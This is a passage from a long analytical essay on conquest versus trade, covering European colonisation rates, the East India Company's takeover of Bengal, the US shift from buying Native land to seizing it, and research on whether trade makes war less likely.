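In January 2026 the United States used force against a much weaker state without trying to annex any of it. American forces struck targets around Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. The rest of the government stayed in office under his deputy. Within days President Trump announced that Venezuela's government would turn over 30 to 50 million barrels of oil, and that the United States would sell it and control the proceeds. The Venezuelan government reported about 100 deaths, a tenth of the number the Correlates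 of War Project requires to classify a conflict as a war.

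## How many societies did the European empires take over?

Most of the rates so far describe states that other governments recognised. Between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries, European empires took over many societies that lacked this recognition. The standard data on wars between states omit most of those conquests.

### Wars missing from the list

For the years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project generally counts a society as a state only if it had at least 500,000 people and received senior diplomats from both Britain and France. In *Before Colonization*, the political scientists Butcher and Griffiths (2025) object that this leaves out dense systems of states in South Asia, West Africa and Southeast Asia. The rule gives 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas, while they find about 219, according to a review of the book in *Asian Review of Books*.

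*Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths, 2020) uses a much looser definition, which requires 10,000 people, autonomy, and sovereignty that the relevant outsiders either accept or do not contest. The number of states depends a good deal on the population threshold. An earlier version required 100,000 people and listed 363 states since 1816, while the newer one lists 482.

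The Ashanti Empire in West Africa had about three million people at its peak but never appears on the standard list of states. The project therefore classifies the Ashanti wars with Britain as "extra-state" wars, meaning wars between a state on the list and an opponent that isn't. Wars in which neither side is on the list go into a third file.

In *The Historical Conflict Dataset (HCD) v1.0*, Noonan and Teorell (2023) reclassified the wars of 1816 to 1945 using Butcher and Griffiths's list of states. They moved 66 extra-state wars and 24 wars between outsiders into the file of wars between states, and added 14 more from another dataset. The standard file contains only 95 wars for 1816 to 2007, according to *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* by Stam, Reiter and Horowitz. That file has none for 1836 to 1845, one of the three busiest decades in the new data.

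Not all the added wars were European conquests. Burma attacked Assam, for example, and China fought Kokand in Central Asia. The new dataset also keeps the threshold of 1,000 battle deaths, so it misses societies that gave in without much fighting.

Adding states and their wars to the standard list doesn't necessarily raise the rate of war, because it also adds many more pairs of states that could have fought. The 23 states on the list for 1820 form 253 pairs, while 219 states form 23,871. The list can also exaggerate how often its members fought. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, point out that China, Iran and Japan join it at seemingly arbitrary dates, often just in time for a war with a European power, so their earlier years of peace aren't counted. A more direct way to measure predation is to ask what eventually happened to each society.

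### Ninety-two countries out of 111

Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, in *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, studied 111 countries that contain about 95% of the world's population outside Europe. Western European powers colonised 92 of them (83%) at some point between 1462 and 1945.

A country counts as colonised if Belgium, England, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal or Spain ruled most of its present territory. Protectorates and indirect rule count, but a sphere of influence does not. Ethiopia counts, although Italy held it for only five years from 1936. Taiwan does not count, because the Dutch and Spanish settlements there in the 1600s were small and most of the present population's ancestors arrived later.

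The 19 countries that escaped include seven that Russia took (Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) and two that Japan took (Korea and Taiwan). Counting these other empires' conquests raises the rate to 101 out of 111, or 91%. Some of the remaining ten arguably didn't escape either. Butcher and Griffiths don't list Afghanistan as a state from 1879 to 1919, when Britain controlled its foreign policy. American settlers founded Liberia and ruled its indigenous majority.

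If the risk had been constant, 83% over 483 years would mean that about 0.37% of the remaining countries fell each year. That is about as low as the 0.34% of dyad-years since 1945 in which the two states were at war, though the two figures measure different things.

The risk of being taken over was much higher after 1880 than in the previous four centuries. At the end of 1880, 62 of the 111 countries were still outside Western European rule. By the end of 1912, 36 of those had come under it, a risk of about 2.7% a year. In the previous four centuries, the risk was about 0.14% a year for each remaining country. At that rate, only about three of the 62 would have come under Western European rule by the end of 1912.

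### What prevented conquest and what only delayed it

Ertan and colleagues measured how developed each territory was before Europeans arrived, using two indexes that run from 0 to 1. One covers technologies such as writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. The other reflects how long and how fully states had governed the territory by 1500.

| Average for each group | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Escaped |
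|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in 1500 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| History of statehood | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Years of agriculture by 2000 | 3,100 | 4,100 | 7,000 |

These differences remain after controlling for geography and disease. Each extra thousand years of agriculture cut the odds of colonisation by about 30%. For a country with the average 83% chance of being colonised, another 4,000 years of agriculture would have lowered that chance to about 54%. Raising the technology index by 0.4 would instead have lowered it to about 67%, though that estimate is less certain.

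Distance also protected people. Each additional thousand nautical miles from Europe by sea cut the odds of being colonised by roughly a quarter, and a mile overland deterred colonisers as much as eleven to sixteen miles at sea. Early development alone explains about a quarter of the variation in which countries escaped, while distance, latitude and disease together explain about half. In the published version of the study, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016), the geographical effects depend more on which countries are in the sample.

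Malaria made no clear difference to whether Europeans colonised a country, but it delayed colonisation considerably. A disease environment one standard deviation worse than average was associated with a delay of roughly 80 to 100 years. Among countries that Europeans did colonise, a technology score 0.2 higher was also associated with a delay, of nearly fifty years.

Europeans traded on the coasts of West Africa, including in enslaved people, for about four centuries before they ruled most of the interior. If disease was a large part of what kept them out, as these estimates suggest, that long period of trade mainly reflects how hard conquest was, rather than restraint.

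The reason early development protected countries is less certain. Ertan and colleagues think organised states with good weapons could defend themselves. But such states may also have been better trading partners, which would have given Europeans less reason to conquer them. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### One country, many societies

This study counts today's countries, many of which did not exist when the Europeans came. Indonesia is one case, colonised in 1755, but Butcher and Griffiths list at least eight states on the island of Bali alone, and two of them, Badung and Tabanan, lasted until 1906. They also list about a dozen states in what is now Nigeria, which the study counts as a single country colonised in 1885.

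Suppose a region contains two of today's countries. One was a single kingdom that stayed independent, and the other was 19 kingdoms that were all taken over. The takeover rate is 50% if we count countries but 95% if we count kingdoms. Large, unified states were more likely to survive, so the true rate for societies is probably higher than 83%.

Nobody has a reliable count of the societies that European empires took over. None of the 120 states that Butcher and Griffiths added to their list in 2020 survived past 1944, but this overstates the danger states faced, because earlier lists already included most of the survivors. Seventeen of the 120 were small German and Italian states that larger neighbours absorbed, and others fell to non-European conquerors.

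Counting people instead of societies gives a much lower rate. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China had about 380 million people in 1820, nearly half of everyone outside Europe. If China counts as uncolonised, the colonised share is at most about half, although by 1820 conquest and disease had already killed much of the population of the Americas.

### From trade to taxes in Bengal

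The English East India Company went from trading partner to ruler. It received its charter in 1600, and by the 1650s it was buying cloth and silk in Bengal, mostly with silver. Bengal was a rich province of the Mughal Empire, which was far stronger than the Company. In 1686 the Company went to war with the empire to get better trading terms, and lost. It had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before it could trade normally again.

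The Company then bought much of what it had failed to take. In 1698 it paid for the right to collect taxes in three villages that grew into Calcutta. In 1717 the emperor let it trade in Bengal free of customs duty in return for 3,000 rupees a year. Its employees also used the exemption for their private business, which cost Bengal's rulers revenue and caused constant quarrels.

By the 1750s, the Company could use force much more easily. The Mughal emperors could no longer defend their provinces, and governors called nawabs ruled Bengal almost independently. The Company had also built a trained army of Indian and European soldiers during its wars with the French in southern India. When the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah captured Calcutta in 1756, after a dispute over the Company's fortifications, the Company sent part of that army north under Robert Clive.

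Clive found allies inside Bengal, including powerful bankers and a general, Mir Jafar, who wanted to be nawab. At Plassey in June 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers faced the nawab's army of perhaps 50,000, but most of that army did not fight. The Company lost just over 20 dead.

Mir Jafar became nawab and promised the Company and its friends more than 20 million rupees. When he fell behind, the Company replaced him in 1760 with Mir Qasim, who signed over the taxes of three districts to pay for the Company troops that now controlled Bengal. Mir Qasim then abolished customs duties for everyone, which removed the advantage the Company's traders had over local merchants. War followed, and the Company won the decisive battle at Buxar in 1764. The next year the emperor granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa.

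Clive expected these taxes to bring in 25 million rupees a year. He set aside 6 million for civil and military costs, 4.2 million for the nawab and 2.6 million for the emperor, which left 12.2 million, or about £1.65 million. The Company could spend this surplus on the cloth it had previously bought with silver, and it largely stopped shipping silver to Bengal.

Almost every factor in the earlier comparison between buying and seizing had shifted in favour of seizing. The Company was more likely to win because its opponents were divided. Force cost it less because local taxes paid the soldiers. It also didn't have to give up its trade, since it could now trade on its own terms.

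*The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri, 2012) argues that colonisers often ruled through existing institutions where these were strong enough, instead of building new ones. In Bengal, the nawab's officials kept collecting taxes until 1772. So a well-organised state could be harder to conquer but easier to exploit afterwards.

Clive's surplus did not last. Military spending rose, employees kept a lot of money for themselves, and a famine in 1769 and 1770 killed millions of people in Bengal. In 1773 the Company had to borrow £1.4 million from the British government. Clive profited more from the conquest than the Company did, since he had personally received £234,000 from Mir Jafar.

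### What Siam gave up

Siam, now Thailand, is one of the 19 countries that escaped, but it had to make large concessions. An 1855 treaty with Britain limited Siam's import duties to 3% and exempted British subjects from Siamese courts. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and Siam gave up its claims to land east of the Mekong, including most of present-day Laos. It ceded western Cambodia to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

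Siam kept its core partly by handing over territory that had belonged to weaker states it had earlier subdued. The wars that Noonan and Teorell added include Siamese campaigns against Kedah, one of those four Malay states, in 1821, and against the Lao kingdom of Vientiane in 1826 and 1827.

Siam was also lucky that Britain and France promised each other in 1896 not to send troops into its central river valley without the other's consent. Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and Fazal found such positions between rivals especially dangerous. The agreement meant that neither empire had to seize the valley to keep the other out.

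Japan conceded less, and for a shorter time. Under pressure from American warships and then from European governments, it opened its ports, accepted limits on its tariffs and gave up the right to try foreigners in its courts. It regained that right in 1899 and full control of its tariffs in 1911, by which time it had colonies of its own.

Both countries kept their independence through coerced settlements. A study that records only whether a country became a colony counts these as complete escapes.

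### Protections that modern states have

Unlike most of these societies, a weak state today has borders that other governments recognise, and it can buy modern weapons and look for allies. Many small states could not hold off a powerful neighbour for a week, yet nearly all of them survive. So the gap in power can't be the only thing that decided which societies fell to the European empires.

The 83% also reflects fewer independent decisions than the number of countries suggests. Eight powers colonised all 92 countries, often while racing one another, and events in Bengal account for two of the cases, Bangladesh in 1757 and India in 1765. If European technology or rivalries had developed differently, dozens of outcomes might have changed together. The figure is good evidence that strong actors can take over most of the weaker societies within their reach, but a poor estimate of the chance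 that a different strong actor would do so.

Rates for modern states have the opposite weakness as a guide to very unequal encounters, because using them assumes that the weaker side is one of the states that recognise one another. In 1884 and 1885, diplomats from Europe, the United States and the Ottoman Empire met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No African government took part. From 1881 to 1912, the eight colonising powers took over 36 countries but fought no wars against one another, so their relations with each other appear in the standard data as 896 dyad-years of peace.

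## Why did the United States move from buying Native land to seizing it?

The United States dealt with Native nations for more than a century, so its record shows how the relationship changed as its power over them grew. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, wrote to a frontier judge that an Indian war was "too serious a thing to risk" for the sake of a few settlers who had intruded on Native land. He thought the taxes for such a war would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and that sending soldiers against the intruders would be cheaper and more just.

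Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, quote this letter and argue that Native nations had the stronger bargaining position at the time, partly because they were arguably better at war. A few months earlier, a Native alliance had killed about 600 American soldiers in one battle in what is now Ohio. Eighty years later, the federal army was fighting Native nations across the West, and Congress had stopped treaties from being made with them.

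### The choice between fighting and negotiating

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) treat a land dispute as a sequence of choices. Each side first decides whether to press its claim or give it up. If both press, they either negotiate or fight, and each side weighs the costs of fighting and of negotiating against what it could gain by fighting.

Suppose settlers and a tribe dispute a valley worth 100 to each side. The settlers would win a fight with probability 0.6, fighting would cost each side 30, and negotiating would cost each side 5. The settlers expect 60 − 30 = 30 from fighting, so they would pay up to 100 − 5 − 30 = 65 for the valley. The tribe expects 40 − 30 = 10 from fighting, so it would sell for 10 + 5 = 15 or more. Any price between 15 and 65 leaves both sides better off than a fight.

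If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 0.9, they will pay at most 35. The tribe would then lose more by fighting than it could expect to save, so it might give up the valley for nothing.

Anderson and McChesney compared this model with the number of treaties and battles in each decade. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, they found that treaties far outnumbered battles from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the period of frequent treaties and few battles a little earlier, to about 1830.

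### Who paid for the fighting

Anderson and McChesney argue that the United States began seizing Native land because settlers no longer had to pay for war themselves. Early settlers who wanted the land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. The Mexican War of the 1840s left the country with a standing army, which grew during the Civil War. Settlers could then lobby Washington to take land for them with soldiers paid by taxpayers across the country.

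*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) states this as a general problem of who gains and who pays. If a war cost a million taxpayers $100,000 in total and won 1,000 settlers land worth $40,000 in total, each taxpayer would pay 10 cents and hardly notice, while each settler would gain $40 and have good reason to lobby for the war. The country as a whole would lose $60,000, even before counting the losses of the people it attacked.

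Cheaper force doesn't explain war by itself, though. If taxpayers cover 25 of the 30 that fighting would cost the settlers in the valley example, the settlers will pay at most 40 for the land instead of 65. The tribe would still sell for 15, so the settlers should get a lower price without a fight. War also requires someone with influence to gain from the fighting itself, or one side to distrust the deal. Anderson and McChesney's account includes people who gained from fighting. According to Reason, officers like Custer needed battles for promotion, and after the Civil War the army's leaders needed to justify keeping a large force. If such people can decide whether a campaign happens in the valley and would gain more than 25 from it (the gap between 40 and 15), no price suits both sides.

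The size of the army also fits the dates imperfectly, so by itself it is a poor explanation for when the government chose force. A federal army defeated the Native alliance in Ohio in 1794, and federal troops were fighting the Seminole in Florida a decade before the Mexican War. After the Civil War, the army shrank while the fighting in the West continued.

Another difficulty is that taxpayers also paid for purchases. A 1790 law made land sales by Native nations invalid unless they were made under a federal treaty, so settlers could pass on the cost of buying land as well as the cost of fighting for it. They would then prefer whichever method opened more land sooner.

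Canada's history offers some support for the idea that it matters who pays for the fighting. Candela and Geloso report that from 1776 to 1867, when London managed Canada's relations with Native peoples and would have had to send the troops, conflicts between settlers and Native peoples there were fewer and less intense than in the United States. Violence increased after Canada began to govern itself. But Britain also had another reason for restraint, because it wanted Native allies against the United States.

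### Courts, squatters and railways

Carlos and colleagues agree that the threat of violence shaped every negotiation, but they put more weight on a gradual loss of Native bargaining power. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled that Native nations could occupy and use their land but could not sell it to whomever they pleased, which in practice made the federal government the only lawful buyer. In the valley example, a tribe with a rival offer of 50 could refuse anything lower. With a single buyer, it might have to accept 15, because its only alternative was to keep land that could be taken by force.

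In 1831 the Supreme Court called the Cherokee a "domestic dependent nation", so they could not sue Georgia as a foreign state. The next year it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia still drove the Cherokee out.

Squatters also put pressure on the government. In 1820 the smallest plot a settler could buy from it was 80 acres, at $1.25 an acre in cash. The total of $100 was 100 days' pay for a farm worker in Massachusetts. Many people settled illegally instead, on or near Native land. In 1807 Congress had allowed the army to remove squatters, but the army rarely did so. As their numbers grew, squatters gained political power, and from 1830 Congress passed laws that let them buy the land they occupied at the minimum price, without competing bids.

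Immigration and high birth rates increased the white population from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million by 1870. Railways then carried settlers into the Plains. When Congress chartered the first transcontinental line in 1862, it promised the builders land along the route, including land that Native nations still owned. It also committed the government to ending those nations' title "as rapidly as may be".

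Carlos and colleagues measured the effect of settlement by following 1,855 present-day counties where Native nations first ceded land between 1790 and 1871. The table shows their figures alongside Anderson and McChesney's comparison of treaties and battles.

| Decade | Counties with a first cession by the end of the decade | Settlers per square mile in the most densely settled neighbouring county, at the start of the decade | Which were more numerous |
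|---|---|---|---|
| 1790s | 3% | 0.2 | Treaties |
| 1800s | 10% | 0.7 | Treaties |
| 1810s | 34% | 1.8 | Treaties |
| 1820s | 50% | 3.6 | Treaties |
| 1830s | 65% | 6.2 | Treaties |
| 1840s | 74% | 10.3 | Battles |
| 1850s | 76% | 16.0 | Battles |
| 1860s | 92% | 25.0 | Battles |
| 1870–71 | 100% | 35.5 | Battles |

Even a few settlers in a neighbouring county made a cession more likely, after allowing for the number of settlers in the county itself. This could partly reflect settlers gathering beside good land they expected the government to open. The table also shows that in about two thirds of these counties, the first cession came before battles began to outnumber treaties. Western counties tend to be larger, so the share of land ceded by then was less than two thirds, but Native nations clearly lost a great deal of territory during the supposedly peaceful period.

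The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of 595 treaties and other land-transfer documents from 1784 to 1911. Conciliatory words such as "peace" and "friendship" gave way to harsher ones such as "relinquish" and "reservation". According to Carlos and colleagues, the terms worsened over the whole century. That fits a slow loss of bargaining power better than a sudden change in the 1840s, although a treaty's tone is only a rough guide to what each side received.

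The two explanations are compatible. In bargaining theory, a weaker side gets worse terms but need not face more wars. Carlos and colleagues' account therefore better explains why treaties became harsher, while Anderson and McChesney's better explains why anyone still wanted to fight when harsh treaties were available.

### Treaties signed under threat

In 1795, a year after losing a war to the United States in Ohio, the Wyandot, Delaware and other nations signed a treaty ceding 11.8 million acres for $210,000, or less than 2 cents an acre. These figures come from a list that Crawford, the commissioner of Indian affairs, sent to the secretary of war around 1840. The government would sell the land for at least a dollar an acre, though part of the difference covered the cost of surveying and selling it.

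American negotiators also pressured chiefs in peacetime. According to the encyclopedia article *Indian Land Cessions*, Jefferson expected that debts to American traders would make chiefs more willing to sell. From 1803 to 1805 William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, bought millions of acres for pennies an acre. He repeatedly threatened to withhold annual payments the government already owed under the 1795 treaty until chiefs agreed to discuss further sales, and he often invited only some of the chiefs to negotiate.

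Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, used the treaties to test a theory of how force affects negotiated prices, and concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for Native land, as the valley example predicts. But prices alone can hide this effect. Carlos and colleagues point out that nearby settlement may have made Native land more valuable, so a nation could have received more per acre even as its bargaining position weakened.

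The total the United States paid is also a weak guide to how voluntary the sales were. Anderson and McChesney cite $800 million for all Native land. *Accounting for Conquest* (Lee 2017) traces that figure to Felix Cohen, a government lawyer who was trying to persuade Congress to hear tribal claims. Cohen told a committee in 1945 that he had not tried to calculate the total, and guessed that it was between $500 million and $1 billion.

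The $15 million that France received for the Louisiana Territory in 1803 mostly bought the United States an exclusive right to acquire the land from its Native owners. Using federal audits, Lee calculated that the United States paid those owners over $2.6 billion from 1804 to 2012. That is equivalent to about $418 million in 1803 dollars, or about 80 cents for each of the territory's roughly 519 million acres. Lee still calls this a drastic underpayment. The total includes later legal settlements, which tribes won because the original deals had been unfair or the government had broken them.

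The Treaty of New Echota shows that a signed treaty did not always mean a Native nation had agreed to give up its land. Georgia wanted the Cherokee Nation's land, which was well farmed and where gold had recently been found. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed the treaty and agreed to move west. The Nation protested that the signers had no authority, and Carlos and colleagues note that the treaty was invalid under both Cherokee and American law. In 1838 the army marched the remaining Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma, and thousands died.

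Candela and Geloso cite an estimate by Matthew Gregg and David Wishart that removing the Cherokee cost the government 3% of American output in 1830. Georgia's settlers got the land, while taxpayers in every state shared the cost. This supports Anderson and McChesney's point about who pays, although the removal happened several years before the Mexican War.

In California, the government kept none of its treaty promises. In 1851 and early 1852, more than 100 Native nations signed 18 treaties, ceding about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and hid them, and the nations lost their land without compensation. One of California's senators explained that miners would enter the reservations as soon as mining there became profitable, and that the entire army could not drive them out. Sixty years earlier, Jefferson had preferred to use the army to drive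 intruders off Native land. The failure in California was a commitment problem within one side, because the government could not make its own citizens respect a deal it had negotiated.

A signed deal often didn't last either. Some counties went through as many as five land transfers, and Carlos and colleagues report that much of this renegotiation came after the United States broke its promises. For example, the government reduced the Great Sioux reservation after miners found minerals in the Dakotas.

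A count of treaties overstates exchange because it includes New Echota and the treaties that Harrison obtained by threats. The end of treaties in 1871 was only partly a move from buying to seizing. The House of Representatives resented having to fund treaties that only the Senate could approve. It was also angry about a proposed 1868 treaty that would have sold 8 million acres of Osage land directly to a railway for 20 cents an acre, putting the land out of reach of ordinary settlers. After 1871 the government continued to acquire Native land by statute and presidential order, and a treaty count leaves out those acquisitions.

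### Trade that lasted longer

The Hudson's Bay Company, an English firm chartered by the Crown in 1670, wanted furs from what is now northern Canada. For about two centuries it depended on Native people to find and trap the animals and bring the furs to its posts. Killing these hunters or driving them away would have ended the supply. Candela and Geloso cite work by Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis, who found that trade gave Native people around the bay a wider choice of goods. Native people responded by working more in the fur trade, and they reached a relatively high standard of living despite recurrent violence in the region.

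The Acadians were French settlers who farmed around the Bay of Fundy, in what is now eastern Canada. They lived beside the Mi'kmaq, who hunted, fished and gathered. Historians describe relations between them as exceptionally peaceful until 1755. The Acadians built dykes to drain coastal marshes and left the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq. They traded farm produce, cloth and tools for furs and game, and the two groups often intermarried.

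In 1671 there were only about 500 Acadians and probably several times as many Mi'kmaq, so the settlers had good reason to keep the peace. By 1755 there were about 16,000 Acadians and fewer than 2,500 Mi'kmaq, yet the Acadians did not take the uplands, which later farmers found fertile. A growing advantage in numbers was therefore not enough to make the settlers seize land.

Candela and Geloso attribute this mainly to the weakness of the state. The French and British governments each claimed Acadia but hardly ruled it, so Acadians who wanted a war would have had to fight it themselves. Because their parish assemblies made decisions almost unanimously, a few families could not easily push everyone else into a war for land.

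The peace ended when outsiders with government backing wanted the land. In 1755 British forces under the governor of Massachusetts deported at least 7,000 Acadians, which pleased New England settlers who hoped to get their farms. The British settlers who followed had the support of officials and troops and repeatedly ignored Mi'kmaq land claims. This fits the theory that settlers prefer trade when they must pay for their own wars. But France had also needed the Mi'kmaq as allies against Britain, which the British settlers did not, and had told its officials not to disturb Mi'kmaq land.

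Both cases suggest that the outcome depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. A farmer could use seized land without any help from its former owners, but a fur company could not easily replace experienced hunters. The Cherokee were productive farmers, but this did not protect them, because settlers could grow crops on the same fields. Demand for land also mattered within the United States. Of roughly 8,000 Native people in Michigan, only 651 moved west, and Carlos and colleagues think the rest resisted more successfully than others probably because white settlers wanted land there less.

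Two trading relationships cannot prove that a need for skilled partners keeps the peace. Quebec, New York and New England each had a far larger fur trade than Acadia, yet all three had frequent violence between settlers and Native peoples. Researchers also study Acadia because it was unusually peaceful, so it is weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. The Hudson's Bay Company's dependence on Native hunters did not protect their land once others wanted to farm it. In 1870 the company sold Canada its claim to a vast territory for £300,000, without the consent of the Native peoples who lived there.

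Powerful actors can also force people to do skilled work. In the 18th century, Russian fur traders in the Aleutian Islands, off Alaska, needed local men who could hunt sea otters from kayaks. They forced the men to hunt by taking their relatives hostage. Families on small islands had few places to flee, but a hunter in the Canadian interior could stay away from the Hudson's Bay Company's posts or sell furs to its French rivals. The company traded with hunters because it needed their skill and had no practical way to force them to work.

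## Does trade make war less likely?

The Hudson's Bay Company had good reason not to attack hunters whose furs it could get no other way. Many writers have hoped that trade also discourages states from going to war. *How trade affects international interactions* (Polachek, 2007) quotes Montesquieu, who wrote in 1748 that "peace is the natural effect of trade."

World totals give mixed support to the idea that trade makes war less likely. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig 2024) compares two centuries of trade with the share of country pairs that used force against each other. In the late 19th century, trade grew while conflicts were frequent, and the period ended in the First World War. Trade and conflict both declined between the wars. After 1945, trade grew and conflicts became rarer, but conflict did not clearly decline further when trade grew rapidly after 1990. Too much else changed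 over these years to isolate the effect of trade from world totals, so most researchers compare pairs of countries instead.

### How trade could prevent a war

The simplest argument is that war interrupts trade, so states that trade a lot have more to lose by fighting. In the earlier example, B did not know whether A was strong or weak, and it risked war because it would get 0.5 of the prize on average from a low offer and 0.4 from a safe one. Suppose war would also cost each side trade worth t. A strong A will then settle for less, so the safe offer leaves B with 0.4 + t. The low offer still brings B 0.5 on average, because B gains t if a weak A accepts but loses t if a strong A fights. Once t exceeds a tenth of the prize, B makes the safe offer and there is no war.

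In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer doubt that the fear of losing trade or investment stops many disputes, partly because a rival that knows how much a state would lose from war can demand more from it. They think economic ties help mainly by giving governments a way to show resolve without using soldiers.

Suppose a state values a disputed island at either 50 or 10, and its rival doesn't know which. A public threat would scare away foreign investment worth 20. Only a state that values the island at 50 would make the threat, so the rival learns that the state is serious before anyone mobilises. A state with no foreign investors can't send this signal. *Investing in the Peace* finds that financial ties contribute to peace even after allowing for trade and democracy.

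Trade may also change what people want. Lan and Li, cited by Thoenig, found that growing foreign trade weakened nationalism in Chinese regions after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. They did not test whether this led to fewer conflicts. Jha found that South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots from 1850 to 1950 than other towns. Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of overseas trade long before then, so fear of losing that trade can't explain the difference. Economic interests can also favour conflict, since firms that compete with imports may gain when a dispute keeps out foreign goods.

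### How much trade a war destroys

The prospect of losing trade can deter war only if war reduces trade by a lot. The largest estimate in Thoenig's review comes from Glick and Taylor, who studied 1870 to 1997. Trade between enemies fell by 85% during a war, trade with neutral countries fell by 12%, and both took about ten years to recover. By that estimate, two countries that fought a two-year war would lose about six years of trade with each other if trade then recovered steadily. In the earlier comparison of buying with seizing, an attacker whose trade with the target was worth 5 a year would therefore lose about 30 more by attacking, which is more than enough to make buying better.

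Glick and Taylor also estimate that the Second World War permanently cost the countries that fought it 6.6% of output, and that lost trade cost them another 2.5%. So lost trade can be a substantial part of the cost of even a very destructive war.

Other estimates are much lower, mainly because they include disputes with little or no fighting. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, found that trade between the two sides fell by a little over a third in the year of a militarized dispute. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, estimated the fall at 8%.

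*Sleeping with the Enemy*, by Barbieri and Levy, followed seven pairs of states from 1870 onwards and found that in most cases war had no significant effect on their trade. Seven pairs are too few to overturn the larger studies, but enemies sometimes keep trading. Russia took 25.7% of Ukraine's exports in 2012 and 9.9% in 2016, two years after fighting began in eastern Ukraine, but it was still Ukraine's largest trading partner.

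### Do trading partners fight less?

Oneal and Russett report that, from 1885 to 1992, two states that both depended economically on their trade with each other were 43% less likely than a typical pair to have a militarized dispute in a given year. Using nearly 10,000 pairs, they also found that past trade helped to predict disputes, especially those that killed soldiers, even after accounting for a pair's history of disputes.

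Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, analyzed 14,341 dyad-years between 1870 and 1938 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Low to moderate dependence went with fewer disputes, but extensive dependence went with more. Barbieri found no effect of dependence on wars, though the data included only 14 wars, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as dependence. Oneal and Russett compare trade between two countries with the size of their economies, while Barbieri compares it with their total trade. Suppose one country has an output of 1,000 and total trade of 20, including 10 with a neighbour. A second country has the same output and total trade of 600, including 100 with the neighbour. Barbieri's measure makes the first country more dependent, because the neighbour accounts for half its trade, compared with a sixth of the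 second's. Oneal and Russett's measure makes the second more dependent, because its trade with the neighbour equals a tenth of its output, compared with a hundredth for the first. Oneal and Russett's measure seems better for the argument about lost trade.

The measure can't be the whole explanation, though. Thoenig reports that Morelli and Sonno measured dependence much as Barbieri did, dividing imports from the other country by imports from everywhere else, and used trade data that Barbieri had helped compile. They consistently found that greater dependence went with fewer disputes.

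Distance also matters, because neighbours tend to have both more trade and more disputes. Suppose heavy trade cuts the yearly risk of a dispute by a third for every pair of countries, from 6% to 4% for neighbours and from 0.3% to 0.2% for distant countries. If 80% of heavy traders are neighbours but only 20% of light traders are, the average risk is 3.2% for heavy traders and 1.4% for light ones. A researcher who ignored distance would conclude that trade more than doubles the risk. Barbieri allowed for shared borders but, as Martin and colleagues point out, not for distance.

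### Which causes which

Even in a careful comparison, researchers may mistake the effect of conflict on trade for the effect of trade on conflict. If traders avoid hostile countries, countries that fight will trade little with each other, whether or not trade prevents fighting.

Two studies from 2004 and 2005 tried to estimate the effects of trade on conflict and of conflict on trade at the same time, and found no sign that trade reduces conflict. Three of the same researchers tried 36 versions of their model in *Trade and Conflict* (Keshk, Reuveny and Pollins, 2010). They again concluded that conflict reduces trade, but that the claim that trade brings peace is not robust. Goenner (2011), in *Simultaneity between Trade and Conflict*, counted the results: trade significantly reduced conflict in eight versions, significantly increased it in another eight, and had no significant effect in most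 of the rest.

Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010), in *Trade Does Promote Peace*, replied that one of the two original studies left distance out of its explanation of conflict and the other did not properly account for the size of countries. When they corrected both problems, trade again reduced conflict. They also argued that if conflict reduces trade, trade must discourage rational leaders from conflict. This argument is weaker than their statistics, because a rational leader may decide that the lost trade is too small to matter, or expect a dependent rival to give way.

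Goenner found serious mistakes in the data used in Kim and Rousseau's 2005 study. For example, the data listed zero previous years of peace between the United States and Canada for every year from 1920 to 1992. With the correct figures, the study's finding that trade increases conflict was no longer statistically significant.

Goenner mainly objected to the earlier studies' method. To isolate trade's effect on conflict, researchers look for an instrument, which is something that affects conflict only by changing trade. The earlier studies used the size of countries' populations and economies, but large countries may also fight more for reasons unrelated to trade. Goenner instead used differences in land per person, which give countries a reason to trade, and each pair's earlier level of trade. Goenner found that trade and conflict each reduce the other. However, earlier trade is a questionable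 instrument, because a long friendship between two countries could have increased their past trade and could still be keeping them at peace.

A newer study, *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses a better instrument for trade, the fact that air transport improved faster than shipping. This helped some pairs of countries more, such as those that are close by air but far apart by sea. The resulting increases in trade made conflicts less likely and less intense from 1962 to 2014. According to CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, doubling the trade between two countries cut their chance of a militarized conflict by roughly 30%. Air travel also brings tourists, diplomats and troops closer, which could affect conflict independently of trade. Even so, this is stronger evidence that trade itself matters than a comparison between countries that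 trade a lot and countries that don't.

### Trade with everyone else

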